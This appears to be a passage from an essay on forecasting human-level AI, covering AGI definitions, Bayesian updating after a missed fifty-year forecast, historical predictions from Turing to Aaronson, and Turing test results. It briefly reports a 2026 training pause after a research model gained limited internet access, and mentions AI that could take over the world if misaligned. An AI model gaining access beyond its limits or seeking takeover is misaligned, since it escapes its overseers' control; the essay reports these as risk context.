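Other forecasters leave out physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes how common definitions of AGI dropped it once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same term as the survey by Grace and colleagues, "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but means only cognitive tasks. Its forecasters' median date was 2030.

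| What must exist | Median forecast | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047, AI researchers in 2023 | No |
| Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116, same survey | No |
| Full automation of remote work | 2045, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI | No |
| AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned | 2038, Toby Ord | No |
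| Flexible, general competence comparable to an individual person's | | Yes, according to an argument in *Nature* |

### Has it arrived already?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego made the argument in the last row, writing in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they start with what general intelligence does not require. Individual people make mistakes and know little about most fields, so a generally intelligent machine may too. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or have a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

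They then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that models have reached the first two levels, and that it is unfair to require the third of machines because few people ever achieve it and nobody requires it of them.

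AI has since come much closer to the third. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The proof is computer-checked. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem of that kind. As late as 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Computing and mathematics was the largest group of answers when the 2023 respondents named jobs that would be among the last to be automated.

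Ord nevertheless sets the bar "a bit higher" than the *Nature* argument. In his Forethought essay, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but once the mist thickens around them, they can't say when they entered it. In March 2026, he thought it was already debatable whether AI was inside the cloud. He forecasts a later point, when AI changes civilisation, because that is when it would disrupt people's plans.

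Another objection is that AI does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's power to transform society seriously but see this gap growing. A computer can check a proof line by line, so AI can make millions of attempts and learn from the failures. Nobody can check a hiring decision or a ten-year research plan that way. An AI's proof of a famous theorem is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than a person's proof would be.

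Results on ordinary work support some of this caution. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the American economy. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the rate will reach 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But "success" here means work of minimally sufficient quality, a much lower standard than beating a good professional.

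AI in late 2026 can do some of the hardest intellectual work but still fails at many ordinary assignments. It doesn't meet the fifty-year test's definition, which requires human performance on virtually any cognitive task, though a reasonable person could now argue that it does. At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems a machine would have to reproduce.

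Forecasters who agreed on a definition could still disagree about what the evidence shows. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. For example, Lifland and colleagues distinguish AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary from AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. They expect the first in 2027 and think the second could follow before the year ends. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts both definitions but argues that faster AI research is evidence only about the first, because AI might still lack the data to master other fields or get stuck on tasks that are hard to specify.

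### A rule that somebody else can apply

Standards for machine intelligence also tend to rise. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people treated chess as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and gave it much less weight afterwards. If standards keep rising, people might conclude after fifty years that human-level AI has not arrived, even if it has met the original standard.

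In the running example, suppose the judges wrongly deny one arrival in five. Under the prevailing expectation, the chance of a verdict of "absent" is 28%, which combines the 10% of futures where AI really is absent with a fifth of the other 90%. Under the long-delay alternative, it is 92%. The likelihood ratio changes from 1:9 to about 1:3.3, so a verdict of "absent" should lower trust from 80% to 55% rather than 31%.

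The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll, described earlier, shows what a better rule might look like. It fixes a level of performance, a share of tasks and a maximum cost. The human baseline is performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as professionals improve with AI's help. A majority of the institute's own panel decides whether the standard has been met.

That rule would still need work before anyone could use it for fifty years. Few of the present panellists will be available in 2076, so it would need a procedure for replacing them. It also counts only commercially available systems. If a company built human-level AI and kept it for its own use, the panel would have to record that human-level AI had not arrived, even though the system would refute every claim that the problem was too hard. A test of technical difficulty should count a working system whether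 or not it is for sale, and it needs a way for outsiders to verify that the system works.

Many public forecasts fall far short of this. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), points out that the prediction can't be scored because it has no definition. Benaich is otherwise unusually careful. He marked his ten predictions from the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

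### What arrival in 2120 would mean

Suppose the judges use a good rule and find that human-level AI does not exist. The prediction that it would arrive within fifty years could have failed because of a wrong belief about how hard the problem is, how fast computers would improve, whether research would continue undisturbed, or whether people would choose to build it.

A 2013 online discussion shows how a forecaster can sort through them in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky was surprised to learn that his colleague Carl Shulman put the median date for AGI late in the century. (Someone who had asked Shulman in person reported an average of 2083.) Shulman noted that AI had already had sixty years of rapidly improving hardware, and that the improvement would probably slow. Extrapolating from progress in games, speech and vision suggested that machines would take decades more to match people even at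 many narrow tasks. Outside groups of enthusiasts, few AI researchers expected AGI before mid-century.

Yudkowsky replied that if AGI arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe before then, "It seems like I'd have to execute a lot of updates." He would conclude that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had nearly stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013, that academic AI research had stagnated, and that machine learning developed for stock trading had hit a limit, stayed secret or failed to generalise. He would also believe that nobody had solved protein folding, that regulation had permanently held back biotechnology, that the world economy had slowed, that forecasts about copying human brains into computers had been badly wrong, and that engineered diseases had not been a danger.

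The list shows which of Yudkowsky's beliefs made a late date seem so unlikely to him. Such a date would have forced him to change his mind about half a dozen subjects, but it required only a few changes from Shulman, who already believed some of the items. Shulman thought a break in Moore's law in the 2020s was quite plausible because chip features were about to reach the size of atoms. He also thought that nanotechnology enthusiasts had been too optimistic before, and that even if genetic engineering to raise intelligence succeeded quickly, most of the benefit would come in the last quarter of the century, when the children had grown up.

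Such a list also lets people check a disagreement early. In 2013, they could start by following progress in computer chips and protein research instead of waiting until 2120. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold was accurately predicting the structures of most proteins, which contradicted one of the things Yudkowsky had expected to be true if AGI took until 2120. This was modest evidence against AGI taking that long, since protein folding could have been solved even if AGI was still far off.

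Another participant asked why Yudkowsky had joined so many items together, and whether AGI would have come early if just one had been false. The reply gave the analogy of a wet garage floor. Someone who finds the floor wet may infer that it rained, that Frank left the door open and that the tools on the lawn have rusted. The rust is on the list because rain would explain both it and the wet floor, even though the rust didn't make the floor wet.

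Only some of Yudkowsky's items could have caused a delay in AI. A halt in computing could do so directly. A slow world economy could delay both AI and nanotechnology, in which case slow nanotechnology would be a sign of the AI delay, not a cause of it. The item about engineered diseases follows from the assumption that civilisation reached 2120 unharmed, so it explains nothing about AI. A forecaster who treated every item as a separate cause would count one economic slowdown several times and end up with too many excuses for the original forecast.

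### When people choose to wait

If fifty years of uninterrupted research fail to produce human-level AI, that suggests the problem is hard, although researchers may instead have spent the time on the wrong methods. The failure is much weaker evidence of difficulty if war or economic collapse interrupted the research. If laboratories close for thirty years, human-level AI will not be developed in that time, whether it was nearly finished or centuries away when they closed.

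A halt in computing growth is harder to classify because what it shows depends on the forecast. A forecast that AI would arrive once computers were a thousand times faster remains untested if they never get that fast. But if the forecaster said only "within fifty years", the expected growth was part of the forecast, so the halt counts against the forecaster's judgement about dates.

People could also hold AI back deliberately, and in 2026 they began to do so on a small scale. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited internet access.

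In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that governments should be able to block risky training and that companies should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

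These delays are almost no evidence that human-level AI is hard to build. If anything, they suggest that it isn't, since people rarely try to restrain a technology that doesn't work. OpenAI stopped because a model had done something it wasn't supposed to be able to do, and Amodei's waiting period makes sense only if AI can already help build its successors.

Deliberate delays so far have been far too short to explain fifty years without human-level AI. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and even twenty waits of 90 days would add only about five years. A forecaster in 2076 who blamed deliberate slowing would have to point to something much bigger, such as a treaty that stopped advanced training for decades.

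### Dividing the update

The running example can include these possibilities. In 800 of the forecaster's 1,000 futures, the prevailing expectation is right about how hard AI is, and in the other 200 the long-delay alternative is. Suppose that, whichever is right, there is a 10% chance of a long deliberate halt and a 5% chance of a war or collapse that stops research. To keep the sums simple, assume that either event would prevent AI from arriving within the fifty years.

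| What happened to research | Futures at the start | Without AI at year 50, prevailing expectation right | Without AI at year 50, long-delay alternative right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continued undisturbed | 850 | 68 | 153 |
| People deliberately halted it | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| War or collapse stopped it | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 188 | 183 |

In 371 of the futures, human-level AI has not arrived by the date. The cause is the difficulty of the problem in 153 of these (41%), a deliberate halt in 100 (27%), and war or collapse in 50 (13%). In the remaining 68, nothing unusual happened and AI is just taking longer than the forecaster thought likely. Confidence in the prevailing view of the problem's difficulty falls from 80% to 51%, whereas in the original example it fell to 31%.

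But 51% is right only for someone who knows nothing about the past fifty years except that human-level AI hasn't arrived. Anyone alive at the time will also know whether there was a world war or a treaty against AI. If there was neither, a halt can't explain the absence of AI, so only the first row applies and trust falls to 31%. If there was a long halt, only the second row applies and trust stays at 80%.

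If a shorter halt stopped all relevant work for ten of the fifty years, the forecaster has seen only forty years of failure, and trust should be 46%, as at year 40 in the original example. This assumes that nothing useful happened during the halt. If chips kept improving, or if the halt covered only the largest training runs, some of those ten years should count too.

Assuming that a halt is equally likely under both views is also unrealistic, since people have more reason to stop AI when it is close. Suppose the chance of a halt is 12% if the prevailing expectation is right and 2% if the long-delay alternative is. Out of 1,000 futures, a halt then happens in 96 where the prevailing expectation is right and 4 where the alternative is, so seeing one should raise trust in the prevailing expectation from 80% to 96%. Seeing no halt is slight evidence against it, and under these assumptions fifty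 undisturbed years without human-level AI lower trust to 28%.

The 96% figure depends on people halting AI because they correctly saw that it was close. They might instead halt it because they wrongly thought it was close, disliked data centres, or feared for their jobs. A forecaster who expects to treat a halt as evidence for the forecast should say beforehand which reasons for halting would count.

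### Conditions and excuses

Forecasters often state conditions. Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when predicting high-level machine intelligence, and Lifland and colleagues made their November 2026 forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". These conditions are legitimate because readers knew about them before the result, but people could still argue over what counts as "major" or "substantial". A 90-day delay could make a forecast about the end of 2027 wrong, but would hardly matter to one about 2076. It would be better to define a slowdown with numbers, for example as any period of more than two years in which governments keep the largest training runs below a stated size.

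For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about world affairs from 284 experts over nearly two decades. For some questions, he asked them beforehand how likely an outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Bayes' rule uses these two likelihoods to calculate how much to revise a belief, so the experts had in effect committed themselves to a revision. When events went against them, they generally lowered their confidence by much less than their answers implied.

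Experts whose predictions failed gave many reasons for not changing their views. Some said that the conditions for their prediction had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said that it had nearly come true. Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada, for example, could point out that the 1995 independence referendum failed by about one percentage point. Others said that the event was still coming and they had only got the date wrong, that politics was too unpredictable to forecast, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. Some said they had made the right mistake, because the opposite one would have been more dangerous.

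All of these defences could reappear after fifty years without human-level AI, and some might be true. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance will be unlucky one time in ten. If the forecast was about a date, "only the date was wrong" admits the very failure that the test was meant to detect. That defence is probably the most tempting, since no later date can ever disprove it. The defence about the right mistake can justify having prepared for AI early, but it can't justify the 90%, because it concerns the consequences of being wrong and not the chance of it.

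Tetlock accepted that such defences are sometimes sound, but he was suspicious because experts used them unevenly. Those whose predictions had failed often said they had almost been right, while those whose predictions had succeeded seldom said they had almost been wrong. The same comparison can help us judge an explanation in 2076. If a forecaster says that a recession in the 2040s invalidated the test, we can ask whether they would have refused credit if AI had arrived despite the recession.

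Stating a condition in advance also has a drawback, because the forecast goes untested if the condition fails. In the example with halts and wars, this happens 15% of the time. A forecaster may be 90% confident in a prediction, but if they add so many conditions that they expect all of them to hold only one time in five, the prediction will probably never be tested.

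## What happened when the first fifty years passed?

Two fifty-year periods have already passed. The first began with Alan Turing's 1950 forecast and ended in 2000, and the second began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and ended in 2006. Nobody set a formal test at the start of either period, but some of the founders wrote down what they expected, and several prominent people gave their verdicts around the fifty-year mark. We can now check those verdicts against another twenty years of AI.

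### What the founders expected

Turing's forecast was about the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

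These numbers belong only to Turing's forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, though people often take them for the test's pass mark. His criterion for the test was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the game was only an illustration within a broader argument. Turing predicted something far short of human-level AI for 2000. He also gave no probability, so nobody can calculate how much a miss should have counted against his reasoning.

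The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more specific. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes his 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. Good expected such a machine to design a better one and set off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he predicted that all this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person to arrive in 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 date.

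Good's 1959 guess applied only if people built the machine within a hundred years, which he called "odds on". If that means a two-thirds chance, he left a third of his probability for no such machine before 2059. Nearly all the rest fell before 2006, so his forecast gave non-arrival by then a probability of about 35%. The long-delay alternative in the running example gives it about 90%. Non-arrival therefore favoured the long delay by less than three to one, even though Good's forecast sounded bold.

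In the most quoted prediction of the period, Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually cite his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates the prediction to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. On the plain reading, Simon was wrong. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines could also do, so Simon may still have meant human-level AI.

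### How many people believed them

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but later writers often exaggerate it. For example, a 1970 article in *Life* magazine reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in under a decade. Minsky denied having said so, and the article had other errors, such as giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

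Most early papers on AI did not mention how soon human-level AI might arrive. Some prominent scientists were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a Dartmouth workshop organiser, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more optimistic. Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see their bets settled.

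Donald Michie conducted the first survey in 1972. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected human-level computing within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later. If we treat those shares as probabilities, the field gave it a little under a 60% chance of arriving by 2022. Its failure to arrive by then would favour the long-delay alternative by only about two to one. The field may have been more confident in 1956, but nobody measured its expectations then.

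Muehlhauser's history gives only one clear example to support the argument that today's AI forecasts must be too optimistic because researchers always have been. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a single specialized task such as configuring computer orders. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against overselling. A few founders' excessive optimism is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about different people using different methods half a century later.

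Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the question for more than forty hours at the time, but might have believed Simon after fewer than fifteen hours spent mostly talking to optimists. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) are less confident that a careful observer could have seen the failure coming. The Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, because its organisers included people who had designed computers and programming tools, and it divided the problem into sensible parts. The best critic was a philosopher with no background in computing.

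That judgement seems fairer, because Muehlhauser admits he was guessing at his own reaction when he already knew the result. There were still some warning signs. Armstrong and colleagues note that the IBM 701, one of the leading computers of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected to build AI on such machines was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

### The verdicts at fifty years

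The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since 1965, wrote in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that after fifty years of effort it was clear to all but "a few diehards" that the attempt to produce general intelligence had failed. He was rounding up, since Turing's paper was 42 years old and the Dartmouth workshop had taken place 36 years earlier.

Dreyfus used "this attempt" to mean rule-based AI, in which programmers try to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. He thought common sense was mostly a skill, like riding a bicycle, which nobody could turn into a list of facts. The programs of the 1970s couldn't follow a children's story because they lacked the background knowledge of a four-year-old. He claimed that this line of research had reached a dead end and that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed. He did not say that AI was impossible, and he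 acknowledged that nobody had proved even the rule-based kind impossible.

He made a more tentative prediction about neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. He welcomed them as an improvement, but thought they were probably getting their "deserved chance to fail". He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and which had already produced a backgammon program as good as a strong tournament player. But he thought substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because people didn't understand how the brain picks out what is relevant, and computers had too little memory to gather statistics on the scale the brain does.

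Turing's deadline of 2000 came next. In his January 1998 lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus judged it highly unlikely that any machine would meet the forecast by then, and he was right.

In July 2006, researchers returned to Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop. McCarthy told them the workshop had fallen short of his hopes because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. He now considered human-level AI likely, but not certain, by 2056. Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within twenty-five years, and many attendees disagreed. Bradbury (2006), in *It's a no-brainer*, reported the meeting's verdict that developers still had far to go.

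The poll mentioned earlier, about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, also comes from this meeting. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives the full results:

| Earliest date | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Only nine people chose a date before 2032. The poll is a poor guide to expert opinion, so this is weak evidence that the field had lost confidence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness. The wording clearly mattered, because only 21% said never when the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

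Two years later, the AI researcher Roger Schank gave up his earlier forecast. In *AI?*, Schank (2008) recalled telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime, which seemed safe because nobody could tell him he was wrong. He now didn't expect them in his lifetime or his grandson's. His main evidence was the failure of expert systems. Human experts get faster as they learn more, but adding rules made the programs slower. People also don't know how they do most of what they do, so they can't write the rules down. He still expected very capable machines for particular jobs, such as one that knew every shipping accident in history.

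The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that this was close to the standard view among AI's "old-timers". They thought human-level AI would take many small innovations, and that they knew roughly how many were missing and how quickly researchers could find them. Their argument is better than simply counting failed years, but it assumes that researchers will keep making progress in the same way.

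Schank's revision was also larger than the passage of time alone could justify. In the running example, human-level AI still has a 36% chance of arriving in the next fifty years after fifty years without it, whereas Schank's forecast of "not in my grandson's lifetime" leaves almost no chance. Schank died in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was probably right about his own lifetime.

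In a 2009 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take a few thousand years. He based this on how little progress AI had made in fifty years. He said that people in the 1960s had supposedly treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, and that researchers had since realised they were competing with a billion years of evolution. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant that four to six times as much scientific history was still to come as had passed since Galileo, and Aaronson said yes. Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson had simply converted a feeling that intelligence was very hard to build into an equally impressive number of years. Aaronson said that was basically correct.

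### What came next

In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the method soon spread through the field. Few people then foresaw how far it would go. When Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 40% picked neural networks, fewer than picked cognitive science. About a third picked methods not yet discovered.

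Language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, eventually fulfilled Turing's forecast. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games in a public online test. Real people passed in 66%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that GPT-4 passed in 54% of games after five minutes of conversation. Each judge in these experiments talked to only one partner, which makes the machine's task easier than in Turing's game.

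A third experiment came much closer to the original game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
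|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When GPT-4.5 adopted it, interrogators picked the model as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Even with minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa beat Turing's 30% overall, although they narrowly missed it among the students, at 28% and 26%.

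The forecast therefore came true around 2023 to 2025, about a quarter of a century late. Passing the test also took far more memory than Turing expected. Storing LLaMa's 405 billion adjustable numbers at sixteen bits each takes more than six thousand times his 10^9 bits. Still, the machines arrived sooner than many enthusiasts expected. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports the estimates of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, whose median date for a 50% chance of passing a Turing test was 2040.

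These results are weak evidence of human-level AI. ELIZA, which understands nothing, came within seven points of Turing's bar. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) adds that the successful tests were in English with American participants, that the models needed an elaborate prompt, and that another team's version had produced different results. Its own test showed that a language model could also pass in Finnish, which should have been harder because models are trained on much less Finnish text.

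### Where Aaronson thought he went wrong

Aaronson returned to his estimate in December 2023. By then he had taken a two-year position at OpenAI to work on AI safety. He had thought that "a few thousand years" expressed radical uncertainty, because he knew of no trend that anyone could reliably extrapolate to human-level AI. He decided he had been wrong to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who predicted none. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

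His remarks from 2009 support this diagnosis. He said that AI might take hundreds of years or tens of thousands, so his uncertainty covered only long waits. If he had spread his probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 years to 100,000, his median would still have been a thousand years, but he would have given human-level AI a 7.5% chance of arriving within twenty years. A constant yearly chance with a median of 3,000 years gives it about 0.5%. Someone who truly doesn't know the date should give the near future a small but not negligible chance.

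Aaronson also defended himself by saying that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, whereas progress had come from making neural networks larger, which neither of them foresaw. He said that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that would have predicted it. One reader agreed that Aaronson's reasons had been good even though he was wrong, and that Yudkowsky had been right for the wrong reasons. Mikhail Belkin, who later co-wrote the argument in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence, commented that learning theory in 2010 had seemed to rule out such progress for the foreseeable future. He thought at the time that new methods could take a hundred or even a thousand years.

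This defence excuses Aaronson for not predicting the boom, but it doesn't justify the estimate. If nobody could have known that neural networks would improve so quickly, nobody could have ruled it out either. Aaronson himself came close to foreseeing the boom in 2014, when it occurred to him that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should make it vastly better than the ones then in the news. He assumed that experts had some good reason for not trying it.

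### Scoring the rules from 2006

Suppose several forecasters in 2006 had known only that fifty years of AI research had failed, and each had used a different rule to forecast human-level AI by 2026. One way to score them is:

penalty = −log₂(probability the rule gave to what happened)

A rule's penalty is 0 if it was certain of the right answer and 1 if it gave that answer a 50% chance, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The table uses the forecasts that Laplace's rule and Davidson's method give after fifty failures. The last row assumes a constant yearly chance with a median wait of 3,000 years.

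| Rule, applied in 2006 | Chance of arrival by 2026 | Penalty if it has arrived | Penalty if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 28% | 1.8 | 0.48 |
| Davidson's method, starting at 1/50 | 17% | 2.6 | 0.27 |
| Davidson's method, starting at 1/300 | 5% | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| "A few thousand years" | 0.5% | 7.8 | 0.01 |

The ranking of the forecasts reverses depending on whether human-level AI has arrived, which people dispute. If it has, Laplace's rule did best and "a few thousand years" did worst, with the evidence favouring Laplace's rule by about 60 to 1. If it hasn't, "a few thousand years" did best, but the evidence favours it over Laplace's rule by only 1.4 to 1. Someone unsure whether AI has arrived should expect Laplace's rule to score better than "a few thousand years" if they think there is at least a 7% chance that it has, and better than Davidson's forecast of 5% if they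 think there is at least a 14% chance.

Scoring the forecasts only from 2006 favors Laplace's rule because it leaves out the previous fifty years of failure, which the rule had given a probability of only 2%. A forecaster using the rule at Dartmouth would have given human-level AI a 0.6% chance of arriving between 2006 and 2026, barely more than the 0.5% from "a few thousand years". Davidson's method gives 8% if it starts at 1/50 and 5% if it starts at 1/300. If human-level AI has arrived, Davidson's method does better than the other two over the full seventy years. But the comparison is unfair because Davidson published his method in 2021, when he knew that the first 64 years had passed without human-level AI.

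A single case can be strong evidence against a rule that gave the outcome almost no chance. It can't show that a rule is calibrated, since that takes many forecasts. It also can't separate rules that gave similar probabilities. For example, if human-level AI has arrived, that favours a forecast of 28% over one of 17% by less than two to one.

By the definition used for the fifty-year test, human-level AI had not arrived by late 2026, so "a few thousand years" scores best. Hardly anyone would call it the best forecast, because the score would be the same whether machines could do nearly everything or nothing. In 2009 Aaronson expected to see AI at the level of an ant and then a frog long before anything like a person. Within two decades, AI could hold a convincing conversation and prove famous theorems. That progress should have changed a forecaster's mind much more than another twenty years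 without human-level AI.

### Right about the methods of their day

Sceptics can reply that they were right about the AI they had seen. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 critique to be weak, but after reading it he decided it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also found it remarkably prescient. The systems that now pass Turing tests learned from examples, as Dreyfus thought an intelligent machine would have to, and don't depend on the hand-written facts and rules that he and Schank attacked.

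This defends their criticism well, but not their dates. As in Nicholas Wu's model, the failure of one approach is only weak evidence about how hard the problem is. Schank also had to assume that no better method would turn up soon to get from "rules don't work" to "not in my grandson's lifetime". Dreyfus had already seen the better method, but his prediction about it was his weakest. He was right that computers in 1992 couldn't gather statistics on anything like the scale of a brain. But memory became vastly cheaper, and engineers made great progress without learning how the brain decides what is relevant.

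Shannon made a better forecast in the early 1960s. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a new kind of machine, in which many components worked together and none had a simple job of its own. He expected nothing spectacular from neural networks in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain, but he thought the research had a long-range future. He gave no date for human-level AI.

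## How well do forecasters revise their timelines in practice?

I. J. Good and Roger Schank each left only a few dated forecasts, made years apart. Today's AI forecasters often revise theirs within months and give reasons, so we can study how they change their minds. We can do this without waiting for human-level AI, because a series of revisions can look unreasonable before anyone knows the right answer.

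### Movement without learning

A forecaster who keeps changing a probability should be learning something, and should therefore be growing more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p × (1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. To measure movement, they square each change in p and add up the squares. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule:

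expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

In their example, someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other, and an observer states the probability that both will land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

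The rule holds because a forecaster can't expect evidence to raise or lower a belief on average. It also holds for the fifty-year test in the running example. Trust could fall by 49 points or rise by 17, and the average of the squared changes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.085. The forecaster's uncertainty also falls by 0.085 on average, from 0.16 to 0.075.

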